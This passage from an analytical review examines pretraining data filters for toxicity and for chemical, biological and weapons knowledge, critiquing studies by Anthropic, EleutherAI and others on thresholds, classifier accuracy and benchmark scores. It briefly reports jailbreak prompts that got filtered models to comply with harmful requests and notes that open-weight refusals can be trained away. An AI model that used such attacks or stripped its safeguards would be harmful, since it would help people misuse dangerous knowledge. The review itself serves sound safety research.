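| 0.7 | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |
| Inverse (removes scores below 0.5) | 73% | −3.1 | −0.9 | +9.7 |

Three of the filters kept about three quarters of C4. The quality filter at 0.9 raised question-answering performance by 1.2%, while the toxicity filter at 0.5 lowered it by 2.0% and the inverse quality filter lowered it by 3.1%. The amount of data removed cannot explain these differences, and the content of the removed text matters at least as much.

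One likely explanation is that toxicity filters remove a lot of good writing. Documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores on average than documents with low toxicity scores. In the Pile, books had the most profanity and sexual content but also high quality scores. When Longpre and colleagues removed the books, which made up only 7% of the data, question-answering performance fell by 2.7%, the same as under the strictest toxicity filter on C4. Removing all the code and mathematics, 19% of the Pile, changed question-answering performance by only 0.1%.

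These results don't show how much of the 2.7% loss on C4 comes from toxic content, because they don't include a model trained on C4 with a random 39% deleted. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, ran such a control on a much smaller scale. They trained compact models on about 100 million words and deleted the 3.39% of sentences that classifiers had marked as toxic or hateful. Performance fell slightly, while the models' preference for stereotyped sentences fell significantly. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences reduced performance by a similar amount but reduced bias less. In that experiment, then, having less data explained the loss of performance, while removing toxic text explained the additional fall in bias. The result may not apply to C4, because a model trained on so little text is more sensitive to losing some of it, and the experiment measured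 bias rather than toxic output.

A developer could also avoid losing data by rewriting toxic passages. Trhlik and colleagues tried this with a large language model as the editor. Performance rose slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little, and they suggest that the editor may have introduced its own style and biases. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) instead steers the editor away from toxic words as it writes. It reports that the rewritten text kept most of its original meaning and that models trained on it were substantially less toxic.

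### Producing and recognizing toxicity

In the toxicity sweep, models that produced less abuse were also worse at recognizing it. The inverse filter gave the best recognition scores of any filter in the sweep on C4, but it also raised toxic output by 15.6%. Longpre and colleagues recommend inverse filters for content moderation models, which need to recognize abuse.

The usual explanation is that a model trained to predict the next word of an insult has to learn which words are slurs, who they target and how people hint at contempt. It can draw on that knowledge when researchers later train it to label hateful text. A model pretrained on strictly filtered text has to learn much of this from the labelled examples, which are few compared with a pretraining corpus. Welbl and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2021. They trained a simple toxicity classifier on the internal activity of their models,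 and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.78 with the unfiltered model to 0.73 with the most strictly filtered one.

More exposure to toxic text may not explain all of the gain from the inverse filter, because removing 8% of the data raises the share of text scoring above 0.5 only from about 24% to 26%. The inverse filter also improved question answering by 1.7% overall and by 4.9% on academic questions. Perhaps the model learned little from many of the pages with almost no measured toxicity, so deleting them improved its performance generally.

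The quality filter also improved recognition at most thresholds, and toxic output rose at all of them. But toxic output also rose when the team removed the best pages, so quality alone cannot be the cause. The unfiltered model in that comparison may have had an unusually low score. Using the unfiltered figures from the toxicity sweep instead shrinks the rise at the 0.9 threshold from about 11% to about 6%.

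Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should preserve a model's ability to recognize toxic text during pretraining and deal with toxic output afterwards, but they did not test the second step.

### Adding 4chan text back

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the makers of WMDP-Bio, tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text instead of removing it. They started with C4 as clean text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse, until these made up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the corpus. They kept the clean text at about 20 billion tokens, so lost data could not affect the results. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters, twice at each share.

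Before any detoxification, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose, up to 20%. They also got steadily better at recognizing toxic text as the share rose, as expected from the 2023 results. General ability barely changed. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at a share of 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. These small differences mean little because the models are weak, and guessing alone gives 25%.

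Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the extra toxicity would be easier to remove. They tried a prompt asking for respectful output and two common forms of further training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They also tried steering, which needs no further training. They found directions in the model's internal activity that separate toxic from harmless text, and pushed the activity toward the harmless side while the model wrote.

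The table compares models trained on clean text with models trained on 10% 4chan text. Each model continued openings from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, and from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Perspective rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The loss on ordinary web text shows how much each treatment damaged the model.

| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
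|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

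The model trained on 4chan text started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic under every treatment. The DPO result is the most persuasive. On RealToxicityPrompts, DPO barely reduced the clean model's toxicity but cut the 4chan model's from 46.1 to 13.0, and the two models ended with almost the same loss.

The same steering setting did more damage to the model trained on 4chan text than to the clean model, which makes the steering results less clear. A fairer comparison is between the clean model under strong steering and the 4chan model under medium steering, which had similar losses (2.88 and 2.85). In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

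The benefit stopped growing at moderate shares of toxic data. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% and then rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. With fine-tuning and DPO, it was lowest at 10% or 15%. Li and colleagues advise developers to experiment to find the best share for their own models.

They attribute the benefit to how a model stores concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has separate internal dimensions, so rare ones share directions with unrelated ones, and pushing against a shared direction disturbs other abilities. More examples of a concept should give it a clearer direction of its own, and they observed this in a tiny model trained on artificial sequences. In the billion-parameter models, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activity of each attention head, one of the components that combine information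 from different words. The classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan text. This supports the explanation, although the difference is small and the trend does not explain why the benefit fades above 10%.

The team also tested whether prompts optimized to break the models' safeguards could make them comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, these attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained on 10% 4chan text. The difference of 15 requests is too small to rule out chance.

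Li and colleagues' experiment leaves open what threshold a filter should use, though they say it gives a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic text. They added posts from one unusually hostile forum to a corpus almost free of toxic text, in steps of five percentage points. A real filter works on a web corpus in which toxic text is mixed with fiction, news and argument, and it often changes the toxic share by less than five points. Perspective again scored the output, and no human raters checked the scores.

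### What carries over to filters for knowledge

These models are small by current standards, and the sweeps of 2021 and 2023 mostly tested what the models wrote before any training in how to behave. Developers give nearly all models such training before release, so the toxicity of the pretrained model now matters less. The experiment with 4chan text suggests that strict filtering can make that training less effective.

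A similar problem could arise when a developer wants a model to refuse questions about a subject that a filter has removed from its training data. Rathi and Radford examined this case for medicine. O'Brien and colleagues ask why filtering seems to give lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. They discuss the hypothesis that a model must understand harmful behavior to avoid it.

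This may be partly because toxicity needs little special knowledge. A model can write an insult with ordinary words, and a toxic prompt supplies the tone and often the vocabulary. But a laboratory procedure depends on particular facts that a model cannot easily work out from unrelated text. Developers who filter out weapons knowledge also usually want the model to be ignorant of the subject, whereas a toxicity filter does some harm if it leaves the model unable to recognize abuse.

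## Anthropic's sweep of a weapons-content filter

In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a sweep of a filter meant to reduce what a model knows about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Chen and colleagues removed documents about these weapons and trained new models on the remaining text. At the threshold they highlight, the filter lowered accuracy on a test of weapons-related knowledge by 2.9 percentage points, with no significant loss elsewhere. That drop was a third of the unfiltered model's small margin over guessing.

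### Ways to score a document

Chen and colleagues count six classification methods, which belong to five families:

- The fine-tuned classifier is a small language model that they trained further on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.
- The prompted classifier is a large language model that reads a written description of prohibited content, which Anthropic calls a constitution, and flags documents that match it. The team tried two versions of the description.
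- The loss comparison uses a model specialized in weapons text. If it predicts a document much better than an ordinary model does, the document probably contains weapons content. The team made the specialist in two ways, by training it on harmful documents and by putting such documents in its prompt.
- The word-pair classifier, built with a tool called fastText, learns which words and pairs of neighbouring words are typical of harmful text.
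- The name list contains weapons-related names that call for extra caution. A document's score depends on how densely those names occur in it.

The classifier has to process the whole corpus, so the amount of compute it needs matters. The prompted classifier and the loss comparison ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's large models at the time. The fine-tuned classifier used a model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, a cheaper model in the same family as Sonnet. The word-pair classifier needs orders of magnitude less compute than the fine-tuned one, and the name list needs the least.

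### Synthetic test documents and F1

The team had no labelled documents for comparing the classifiers, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The harmless documents were the model's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For the harmful ones, a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse requests answered questions from WMDP, the weapons-proxy benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio.

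They compared the classifiers by F1, calculated from precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A classifier with perfect precision that finds half the harmful documents scores 0.67. The prompted classifier, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. Running Sonnet on the entire corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier.

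Because precision cannot exceed 1, these F1 scores also imply a recall of at least F1 / (2 − F1). The prompted classifier therefore caught at least 92% of the harmful synthetic documents, and the fine-tuned classifier at least 89%.

Filtering a pretraining corpus is much harder because harmful documents are rarer there. Suppose half the test documents were harmful, and the fine-tuned classifier had a precision and recall of 94%. It would have wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless documents. If one document in a thousand is harmful in the pretraining corpus (an invented figure), the same error rates give a precision of about 1.5% and an F1 of about 0.03.

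The synthetic documents are probably also easier to classify than web pages. Each one answers a single question, whereas a long article may mention a dangerous detail only once. A different version of the model wrote each group of documents, so a classifier could partly tell the groups apart by style.

Chen and colleagues also reviewed samples of the documents flagged as harmful and found the kind of information they wanted to remove. This is evidence that the classifier is precise, but reviewing flagged documents cannot show how many harmful ones the classifier missed.

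### A third of a small margin

The team refilled each filtered dataset to match the unfiltered one in size, then tested each pair of models on WMDP questions and on harmless abilities. For multiple-choice tests they report a relative score:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. A score above 1 means that filtering improved the result.

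The main result comes from a threshold of 0.939.

| | Accuracy on WMDP questions | Points above chance (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 33.7% | 8.7 |
| Filtered model | 30.8% | 5.8 |
| Difference | 2.9 points | 2.9, or 33% of 8.7 |

The relative score is 5.8 / 8.7, or 0.67. Dividing by the unfiltered model's margin above chance allows comparison between models with different accuracy before filtering. The strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues lowered accuracy on all the WMDP-Bio questions by 12.9 points, more than four times the 2.9-point drop from Anthropic's filter. But their unfiltered model was 27.8 points above chance, so the filter reduced that margin by 46%, much closer to Anthropic's 33%.

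The division also magnifies errors when the unfiltered model scores close to chance. A one-point error in the filtered model's accuracy changes Anthropic's relative score by 11 percentage points and O'Brien and colleagues' by less than 4.

Chen and colleagues report both accuracies with an error of ±0.4 points but don't explain what that error measures. It probably reflects variation between repeated measurements. It can hardly include the error from the choice of test questions, because at an accuracy near 34%, reducing that error to 0.4 points would take about 14,000 questions, far more than WMDP contains. If the ±0.4 values are treated as independent standard errors, the drop of 2.9 points is very unlikely to be chance and the true reduction probably lies between about 22% and 44%, but the real uncertainty is larger.

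It is also unclear how much weapons-related knowledge the unfiltered model had. It scored 33.7%, well below the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer. A model could score 8.7 points over chance from cues like answer length alone. The drop after filtering suggests that at least some of that margin depended on the removed text, but a model with so little measurable knowledge is a poor test of how much a filter can remove.

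Anthropic describes the model only as "medium" in size. A stronger model might learn more from the weapons text that the filter missed, or work out more of the missing knowledge from ordinary science. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the same filter would affect a model as capable as those Anthropic sells.

The test also omits two of the four kinds of weapon the filter was meant to address. WMDP has sections on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but none on radiological or nuclear weapons.

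### How the threshold was chosen

Chen and colleagues say a developer can adjust the threshold to the use case, and they call 0.939 their selected threshold. They apparently chose it after seeing the results. That would be reasonable for a developer picking a filter, but it means the effect is likely to be smaller in a new run than the one they report.

Suppose the sweep had covered ten thresholds that all had the same real effect, and each filtered model's accuracy had a random error of 0.4 points. The lowest of the ten accuracies would on average be about 0.6 points below the true value. That is 7% of the 8.7-point margin, so a true reduction of 26% would typically be measured as 33%. Choosing a threshold partly because the harmless abilities look intact would bias the results for those abilities in the same way. A second pair of models trained at 0.939 would remove this bias.

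The team does not report what share of the corpus the filter removed at the 0.939 threshold or any other. The share could have been 0.1% or 5%, so readers cannot compare this sweep with the others by amount of data removed.

The team also did not test whether further training on weapons text would restore the missing knowledge. They list this as future work, along with how much an attacker could recover by putting the information in the prompt. Rathi and Radford cite this experiment and one by O'Brien and colleagues as a promising sign that filtering can "robustly and effectively" reduce dangerous capabilities, though of the two experiments, only the one by O'Brien and colleagues tested robustness to retraining.

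### Five harmless abilities

The knowledge curves plot the relative score for weapons-related knowledge on the vertical axis against the score for a harmless ability on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. A good filter produces points that are low, because weapons-related knowledge has fallen, and close to 1 on the horizontal axis, because the model has kept the harmless ability.

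Chen and colleagues drew one such curve for each of five abilities: natural science (the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU), MMLU as a whole, prose, code and mathematics. For prose and code they measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and calculated the score differently:

score = 2 − (filtered perplexity / unfiltered perplexity)

A model whose perplexity rises by 5% scores 0.95. On every scale, 1 means no change, but equal scores don't mean equal damage. A score of 0.95 on a multiple-choice test means the model has lost 5% of its margin over guessing, while on prose it means the model's loss has risen by about 0.05, however far the model is from guessing.

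Filtering did not appear to harm performance on natural science, MMLU, prose or code. The mathematics results were noisy, and filtering seemed to help at some thresholds and hurt at others. There is no obvious reason why removing weapons text should do either, so the swings are probably random. They may be large because the unfiltered model was weak at mathematics. If it scored only two points above random guessing, for example, a half-point error would move the relative score by 25 percentage points.

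Natural science is the most informative of the five because it is closest to the target. The team used it to compare filters because they observed that an overly aggressive filter mainly damages this ability. At 0.939 they found no significant drop in it, but a small drop could easily go undetected. If the unfiltered model was about nine points above chance in natural science as well, losing a tenth of that margin would lower its accuracy by less than a point, while a test of several hundred questions has a standard error of nearly two points. The results are therefore stronger evidence against severe damage to ordinary chemistry and biology than against mild damage.

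### When a better classifier makes a worse filter

Chen and colleagues tried combining the fine-tuned classifier with two of the other methods before settling on the classifier alone. Using the name list in parallel with the classifier to flag documents did not consistently improve the trade-off between removing weapons-related knowledge and keeping natural science knowledge. The classifier may already have caught most of the documents containing those names.

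Anthropic also added the prompted classifier as a second step. Models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on weapons-related knowledge than models trained without any filter, even though this classifier had the highest F1 of all and should have made the filter more accurate.

The design is part of the explanation. In a two-step filter, the second classifier normally rechecks only the documents that the first has flagged, as in the biothreat filter of O'Brien and colleagues, so it cannot flag new ones. If Anthropic's filter worked this way, the second step could improve precision, and so protect natural science, but it could not remove any weapons text that the fine-tuned classifier had missed.

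On real documents, the prompted classifier probably cleared many more of the pages that help a model answer WMDP questions than its recall of at least 92% would suggest. If the fine-tuned classifier flags 90 of every 100 target documents, a prompted classifier with that recall would confirm about 83 of them, leaving 17 in the corpus instead of 10. Missing seven more documents per 100 might weaken the filter noticeably, but it would be surprising if that eliminated the filter's effect.

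Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause may be distribution shift, meaning that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones used to compare the classifiers. This is plausible because a synthetic document answers a WMDP question directly, while a research article might contain the same fact in its methods section and seem harmless as a whole.

But distribution shift should have affected the fine-tuned classifier too. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes training classifiers of the same general type on synthetic prompts and responses generated from a constitution. The fine-tuned filter was probably trained on synthetic text as well, since the team had no labelled documents for its tests, yet it worked on the real corpus. Distribution shift can explain why F1 was a poor guide, but it can't by itself explain why one classifier worked and the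 other didn't.

The team also suggests that this difference may arise because harm is too nuanced to define in a short prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn the boundary from many examples.

The choice of test is another possible explanation, because WMDP's questions cover only proxies for dangerous knowledge. A classifier with a narrow definition of weapons content would correctly keep an ordinary virology article, even though the article would help a model on the test. A less discriminating classifier would remove the article and appear to be the better filter. If so, the prompted classifier might have been quite good at finding dangerous text. Its high F1 is some evidence against this explanation, however, because the classifier flagged nearly all the synthetic documents based on WMDP questions.

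None of these explanations accounts for a score above the unfiltered model's, since keeping every document would only bring the relative score back to 1. The small excess may be noise, because a relative score near 1 has a standard error of about 0.065 if both accuracies have a standard error of 0.4 points. The replacement documents could also have raised the score if the two-step filter mostly removed text that is useless for the test, such as news reports about attacks, and some of the documents that replaced it contained more relevant science.

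Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by hand-labelling a few hundred real documents on which the two classifiers disagreed, but the team reports no such check. Developers can compare filters more reliably by training small models on the filtered data, because a classifier's score on synthetic documents can give the wrong ranking.

### Weapons filters in released models

Developers disclose much less about the filters they use for their released models. Stella Biderman, who leads the research nonprofit EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and concerns about copyright.

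OpenAI has made the clearest disclosure. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It removed "certain harmful data" related to CBRN weapons during pretraining, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI reused the filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model, and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, which would also have reduced the models' exposure to harmless biology. OpenAI does not report a threshold, a filtering rate or results for an unfiltered version, so outsiders cannot tell how much either measure changed what the models know.

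Other disclosures are vaguer. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes using safety classifiers to keep harmful or sensitive content out of the training data, and gives sexual content involving minors as its example. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data for a family of open-weight models. The accompanying policies cover instructions for harmful activities but do not single out weapons.

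The American developer Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, with 501 billion parameters, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and personal data from the pretraining corpus. It leaves filters for specific harms to future models. Filtering could matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals and run it without outside monitoring.

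Anthropic publicly describes relying on other protections. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. The safeguards it lists for the deployed model include classifiers that monitor conversations, later review of harmful interactions, and rewards for people who report ways around the protections, but not a pretraining filter. The *System Card* (2025) for the model says only that data cleaning and filtering included "deduplication and classification", and Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, in similarly general terms.

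An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse has since explained publicly why the company did not consider filtering the right approach for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only narrowly relevant text had a fairly small effect on the models' abilities in these areas. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and effective filtering would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful for science. Models that can search for information also depend less on what they learned in pretraining. The employee gave no thresholds, filtering rates or test scores, so it is hard to tell whether these later experiments contradict the 2025 sweep. The sweep's 2.9-point reduction on a multiple-choice test is compatible with a small effect on the ability to help someone make a weapon.

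## A two-stage biothreat filter at several levels of strictness

O'Brien and colleagues published a study of a biothreat filter in the same month that Anthropic described its weapons filter. They included filtering rates, code and trained models, which Anthropic's account lacks. They filtered one corpus at three levels of strictness and trained five filtered models of 6.9 billion parameters. Four of these scored almost the same on tests of target knowledge. The fifth, trained with the mildest filter, kept noticeably more of that knowledge, but it is missing from the paper's results table.

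### The word list

A two-stage filter runs a simple check on every document and a more compute-intensive one only on documents that look suspicious. Here the first check uses a list of 6,178 biological terms. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the corpus, and one with two or more goes to a classifier. O'Brien and colleagues give three examples. A sentence about Albert Camus passes the first check. A reminder to cover your cough is flagged by the first check, but the classifier clears it. The classifier removes the third text, which sets out the steps for creating a pathogen.

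The list comes from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology collected by the makers of WMDP-Bio. The team had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extract technical terms from 15,231 of these papers and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the hazardous papers, with ordinary biology papers making up most of the rest. Because the ordinary papers outnumbered the hazardous ones by roughly three to one, a term could meet this loose requirement by being about twice as common in a hazardous paper as in an ordinary one. Many of the terms are therefore everyday laboratory methods or parts of the immune system.

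The list's recall of 98% and precision of 44% to 58% come from labelled test documents, and the recall figure doesn't cover ordinary web pages. The team drew the web pages in one test set from documents the list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. Adding these pages raised recall from 98.02% to 98.21%, exactly the increase expected if the list caught all 1,027 target pages among them. Nobody has measured how much target text on the web contains fewer than two of the list's terms.

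The same web pages give a rough estimate of the list's precision on the real corpus. Llama classified about 8,500 of roughly 75,000 flagged pages, or 11%, as target text. Its instructions were to count borderline cases as target, so the true share may be lower. If the same share holds for all the pretraining documents that the list flags, target documents make up about 1% of the corpus, plus any that the list misses.

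### The classifier

The classifier is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small open model suited to classifying text. The team fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of which were target text.

A classifier trained only on scientific papers might fail to recognize the same facts in a lecture or a news story. The team therefore had a smaller Llama model rewrite each hazardous paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They also added most of the flagged web pages that Llama had labelled to the training data. The classifier processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so only longer documents need to be split.

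The filter took 0.83% as much computation as a training run. About two thirds of that went on Llama's labels and rewritten documents, and this part does not grow with the corpus. Scoring the flagged pretraining documents took about 0.2% of the training computation. Scoring every document would have taken up to twelve times as much, or roughly 2.6%, so the word list saves a useful amount of computation but isn't essential. Filtering should take a smaller share for larger models, because training them takes more computation per token and filtering does not.

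### Harmless text removed by mistake

O'Brien and colleagues used the 0.0105 threshold for their main experiments. They preferred removing too much text to missing target text, and they tuned the filter only a little to avoid fitting it to the test.

At this threshold, the filter removes a flagged document even if the classifier gives it a 98.9% chance of being harmless. The paper's randomly chosen examples of what this filter removed from the annealing data include a report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a programmer's question about hiding source code, and a set of French translation exercises. Others are ordinary medical research, such as a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease.

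The team suggests two causes: non-technical writing about COVID-19 shares vocabulary with virology, and translations may confuse the classifier because it learned only from English text. They acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates, but they did not measure precision or recall on the real corpus because labelling enough documents would have been too much work. They infer from the fall in WMDP-Bio scores that recall is high enough. The lower scores are reasonable evidence of recall for text containing the knowledge the test covers, but not for target text in general.

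### Three levels of strictness

| Level | What the filter removes | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | Flagged documents that score above 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |
| Threshold 0.0105 | Flagged documents that score above 0.0105 | not reported | 4.96% |
| List alone | Every flagged document | 8.42% | 9.36% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier confirms about 11% of the flagged pretraining documents, the same share that Llama labeled as target text. This is expected because the classifier learned partly from Llama's labels. The list alone removes about 34.5 million pretraining documents, and if Llama's labels are right, some 30 million of them are harmless.

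The strictest level drops the classifier and removes every document the word list flags, so this is not a pure threshold sweep. The effect is the same as setting the classifier's threshold to zero, but the extra documents it removes are ones the classifier scores as almost certainly harmless, and they are removed only because the word list flagged them.

The levels also differ in what replaces the removed text. At 0.0105, the team refilled the annealing data with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared. Filtering with the list alone leaves no flagged documents to use as replacements. A difference in results between these two levels could therefore come from the target text they remove or from the harmless science that only the 0.0105 level keeps.

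### Target knowledge in four filtered models

The paper's results table covers the unfiltered model and four filtered ones, which use different combinations of the two stricter filter levels in pretraining and annealing. In the tables below, "Classifier" means the word list followed by the classifier at a threshold of 0.0105. The scores are from WMDP-Bio's robust questions, which exclude the shortcut questions, and from its cloze version.

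| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Robust multiple-choice | Cloze | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% |
| List alone | List alone | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% |
| List alone | Classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% |
| Classifier | Classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% |
| Classifier | List alone | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% |

Every filter cut the average from about 40% to 30% or 31%. The paper's strong filter uses the list alone in both phases, and its weak filter adds the classifier during annealing.

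The four filtered models score within about one point of each other, and their order depends on the test. The weakly filtered model scores lowest of the four on the multiple-choice questions but highest on the cloze version. The strongly filtered model scores lowest on the cloze version but third on the multiple-choice questions. If one filter removed more knowledge than the others, its model should score lowest on both tests.

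Differences this small are within the tests' standard error of 1.3 to 1.6 points. The paper gives three values for the unfiltered model's robust score, and even these span 0.6 points.

The tests may also fail to detect further losses of target knowledge, because all four models score close to what a model can reach by guessing or by reading only the answer choices.

A developer can also reach scores this low without filtering. The team applied circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes target text, to the unfiltered model. This lowered its average to 29.3%, according to EleutherAI's documentation page for the model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by about 5 points. A variant that also trains the model against deliberate disturbances of its internal activity reached 25.9% with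 almost no loss on HellaSwag. On these tests alone, filtering has no advantage over circuit breaking, which costs less, so the argument for filtering depends on how well its effects survive further training.

### General ability

The team measured general ability with four tests: MMLU, LAMBADA, HellaSwag and PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
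|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.92% | 76.44% | 47.08% | 55.75% | 56.05% |
| List alone | List alone | 43.21% | 75.73% | 47.29% | 55.90% | 55.53% |
| List alone | Classifier | 44.82% | 76.88% | 54.05% | 55.78% | 57.88% |
| Classifier | Classifier | 43.91% | 78.35% | 51.81% | 55.41% | 57.37% |
| Classifier | List alone | 43.16% | 77.20% | 48.86% | 55.67% | 56.22% |

The filtered models' averages range from 55.53% to 57.88%, compared with 56.05% for the unfiltered model. Three of the four filtered models appear slightly better than the unfiltered one.

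That improvement comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, the last-word test, whose scores are erratic in this study. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score fell from 63% to 47% during annealing, although annealing is meant to improve a model. In the experiment with extra multiple-choice training, the paper gives the unfiltered model's starting score on LAMBADA as 51.87% instead of 47.08%. Using that experiment's figures for all four tests raises the unfiltered average to 57.3%. The weakly filtered model is then about half a point ahead, and the two models annealed with the list alone are one to two points behind.

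Without LAMBADA, all five models average between 58.3% and 59.2%. Filtering at these levels evidently didn't harm general ability much, but the scores don't show that it helped.

The small declines on MMLU are more credible. Both models annealed with the list alone lost about 1.7 points, while those annealed with the classifier lost 0.1 and 1.0. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so its standard error is about 0.4 points. Lost biology knowledge probably doesn't explain all of the 1.7-point decline. The team counts four of the 57 subjects as biology, and if all subjects had equal weight, those four would have to fall by about 24 points on average to account for it. Some of the loss may be in medicine and other subjects that draw on the removed papers.

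O'Brien and colleagues also caution that removing this much data may change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect. Losing knowledge of vaccine manufacturing or the economics of the pandemic, for example, would hardly affect any of these four scores.

### Different filters for pretraining and annealing

Mixing the filters let the team train four filtered models with only two pretraining runs. The team annealed each pretrained model in two ways, and annealing uses a tenth as much text as pretraining. This saved money, which was a constraint because the team did all its pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000.

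The design also lets readers compare the choice of filter in each phase separately. The table gives the average of the two models that share each choice.

| Shared choice | Target knowledge | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| List alone in pretraining | 30.1% | 56.7% |
| Classifier in pretraining | 30.7% | 56.8% |
| List alone in annealing | 30.4% | 55.9% |
| Classifier in annealing | 30.4% | 57.6% |

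Adding the classifier in pretraining made almost no difference to either average. Adding it in annealing left target knowledge unchanged and raised general ability by 1.7 points. Much of that gain again comes from LAMBADA, but the models annealed with the classifier also scored 1.2 points higher on MMLU.

The classifier may matter more in annealing because the annealing mix has far more scientific papers and practice questions than the pretraining corpus, so each harmless document that the list removes is probably worth more to the model. The classifier also cleared scientific documents that the team could use to replace the removed ones. Still, each comparison has only two models per side, and the two that share a pretraining filter also share a training run, so an accident in that run would affect both.

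O'Brien and colleagues say their most effective setup uses the list in pretraining and the classifier in annealing. It had the highest general average, and its filtering takes 0.61% of training compute, compared with 0.83% when the classifier is used in both phases. However, the list removes far more harmless pretraining text than the classifier would, so a developer short of training data might prefer the classifier in both phases, which had nearly the same results.

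Most of the effect on target knowledge was already present before annealing. EleutherAI lists average scores of 37.2% for the unfiltered model, 29.5% for the model filtered with the list and 29.1% for the model filtered with the classifier. Annealing then raised the unfiltered model's score by 2.5 points, and the scores of the list and classifier models that kept the same filter by 0.4 and 1.4 points respectively.

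These results do not show whether filtering only one phase would be enough. Every filtered model in the table had some filter in both phases, so we don't know how much knowledge an unfiltered annealing phase would have restored. This matters in practice because the annealing dataset is much smaller, so filtering it takes much less compute.

### The model filtered at 0.5

All four filtered models in the paper's results table are on the flat part of the knowledge curve, where stricter filtering makes no visible difference. The model filtered at a threshold of 0.5 in both phases would show where the curve falls. O'Brien and colleagues trained and released this model, but the paper gives its filtering rates and not its scores. The page that collects the released models marks its results as "Not Included".

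According to EleutherAI's documentation, the filtered model scored 38.02% on the robust questions and 29.37% on the cloze version, for an average of 33.70%. Its average on general benchmarks was 55.83%, almost the same as the unfiltered model's.

Adding this model gives a four-point curve, where each point is a model trained with the same filter in both phases. The last column shows each drop in score divided by the additional share of annealing documents removed.

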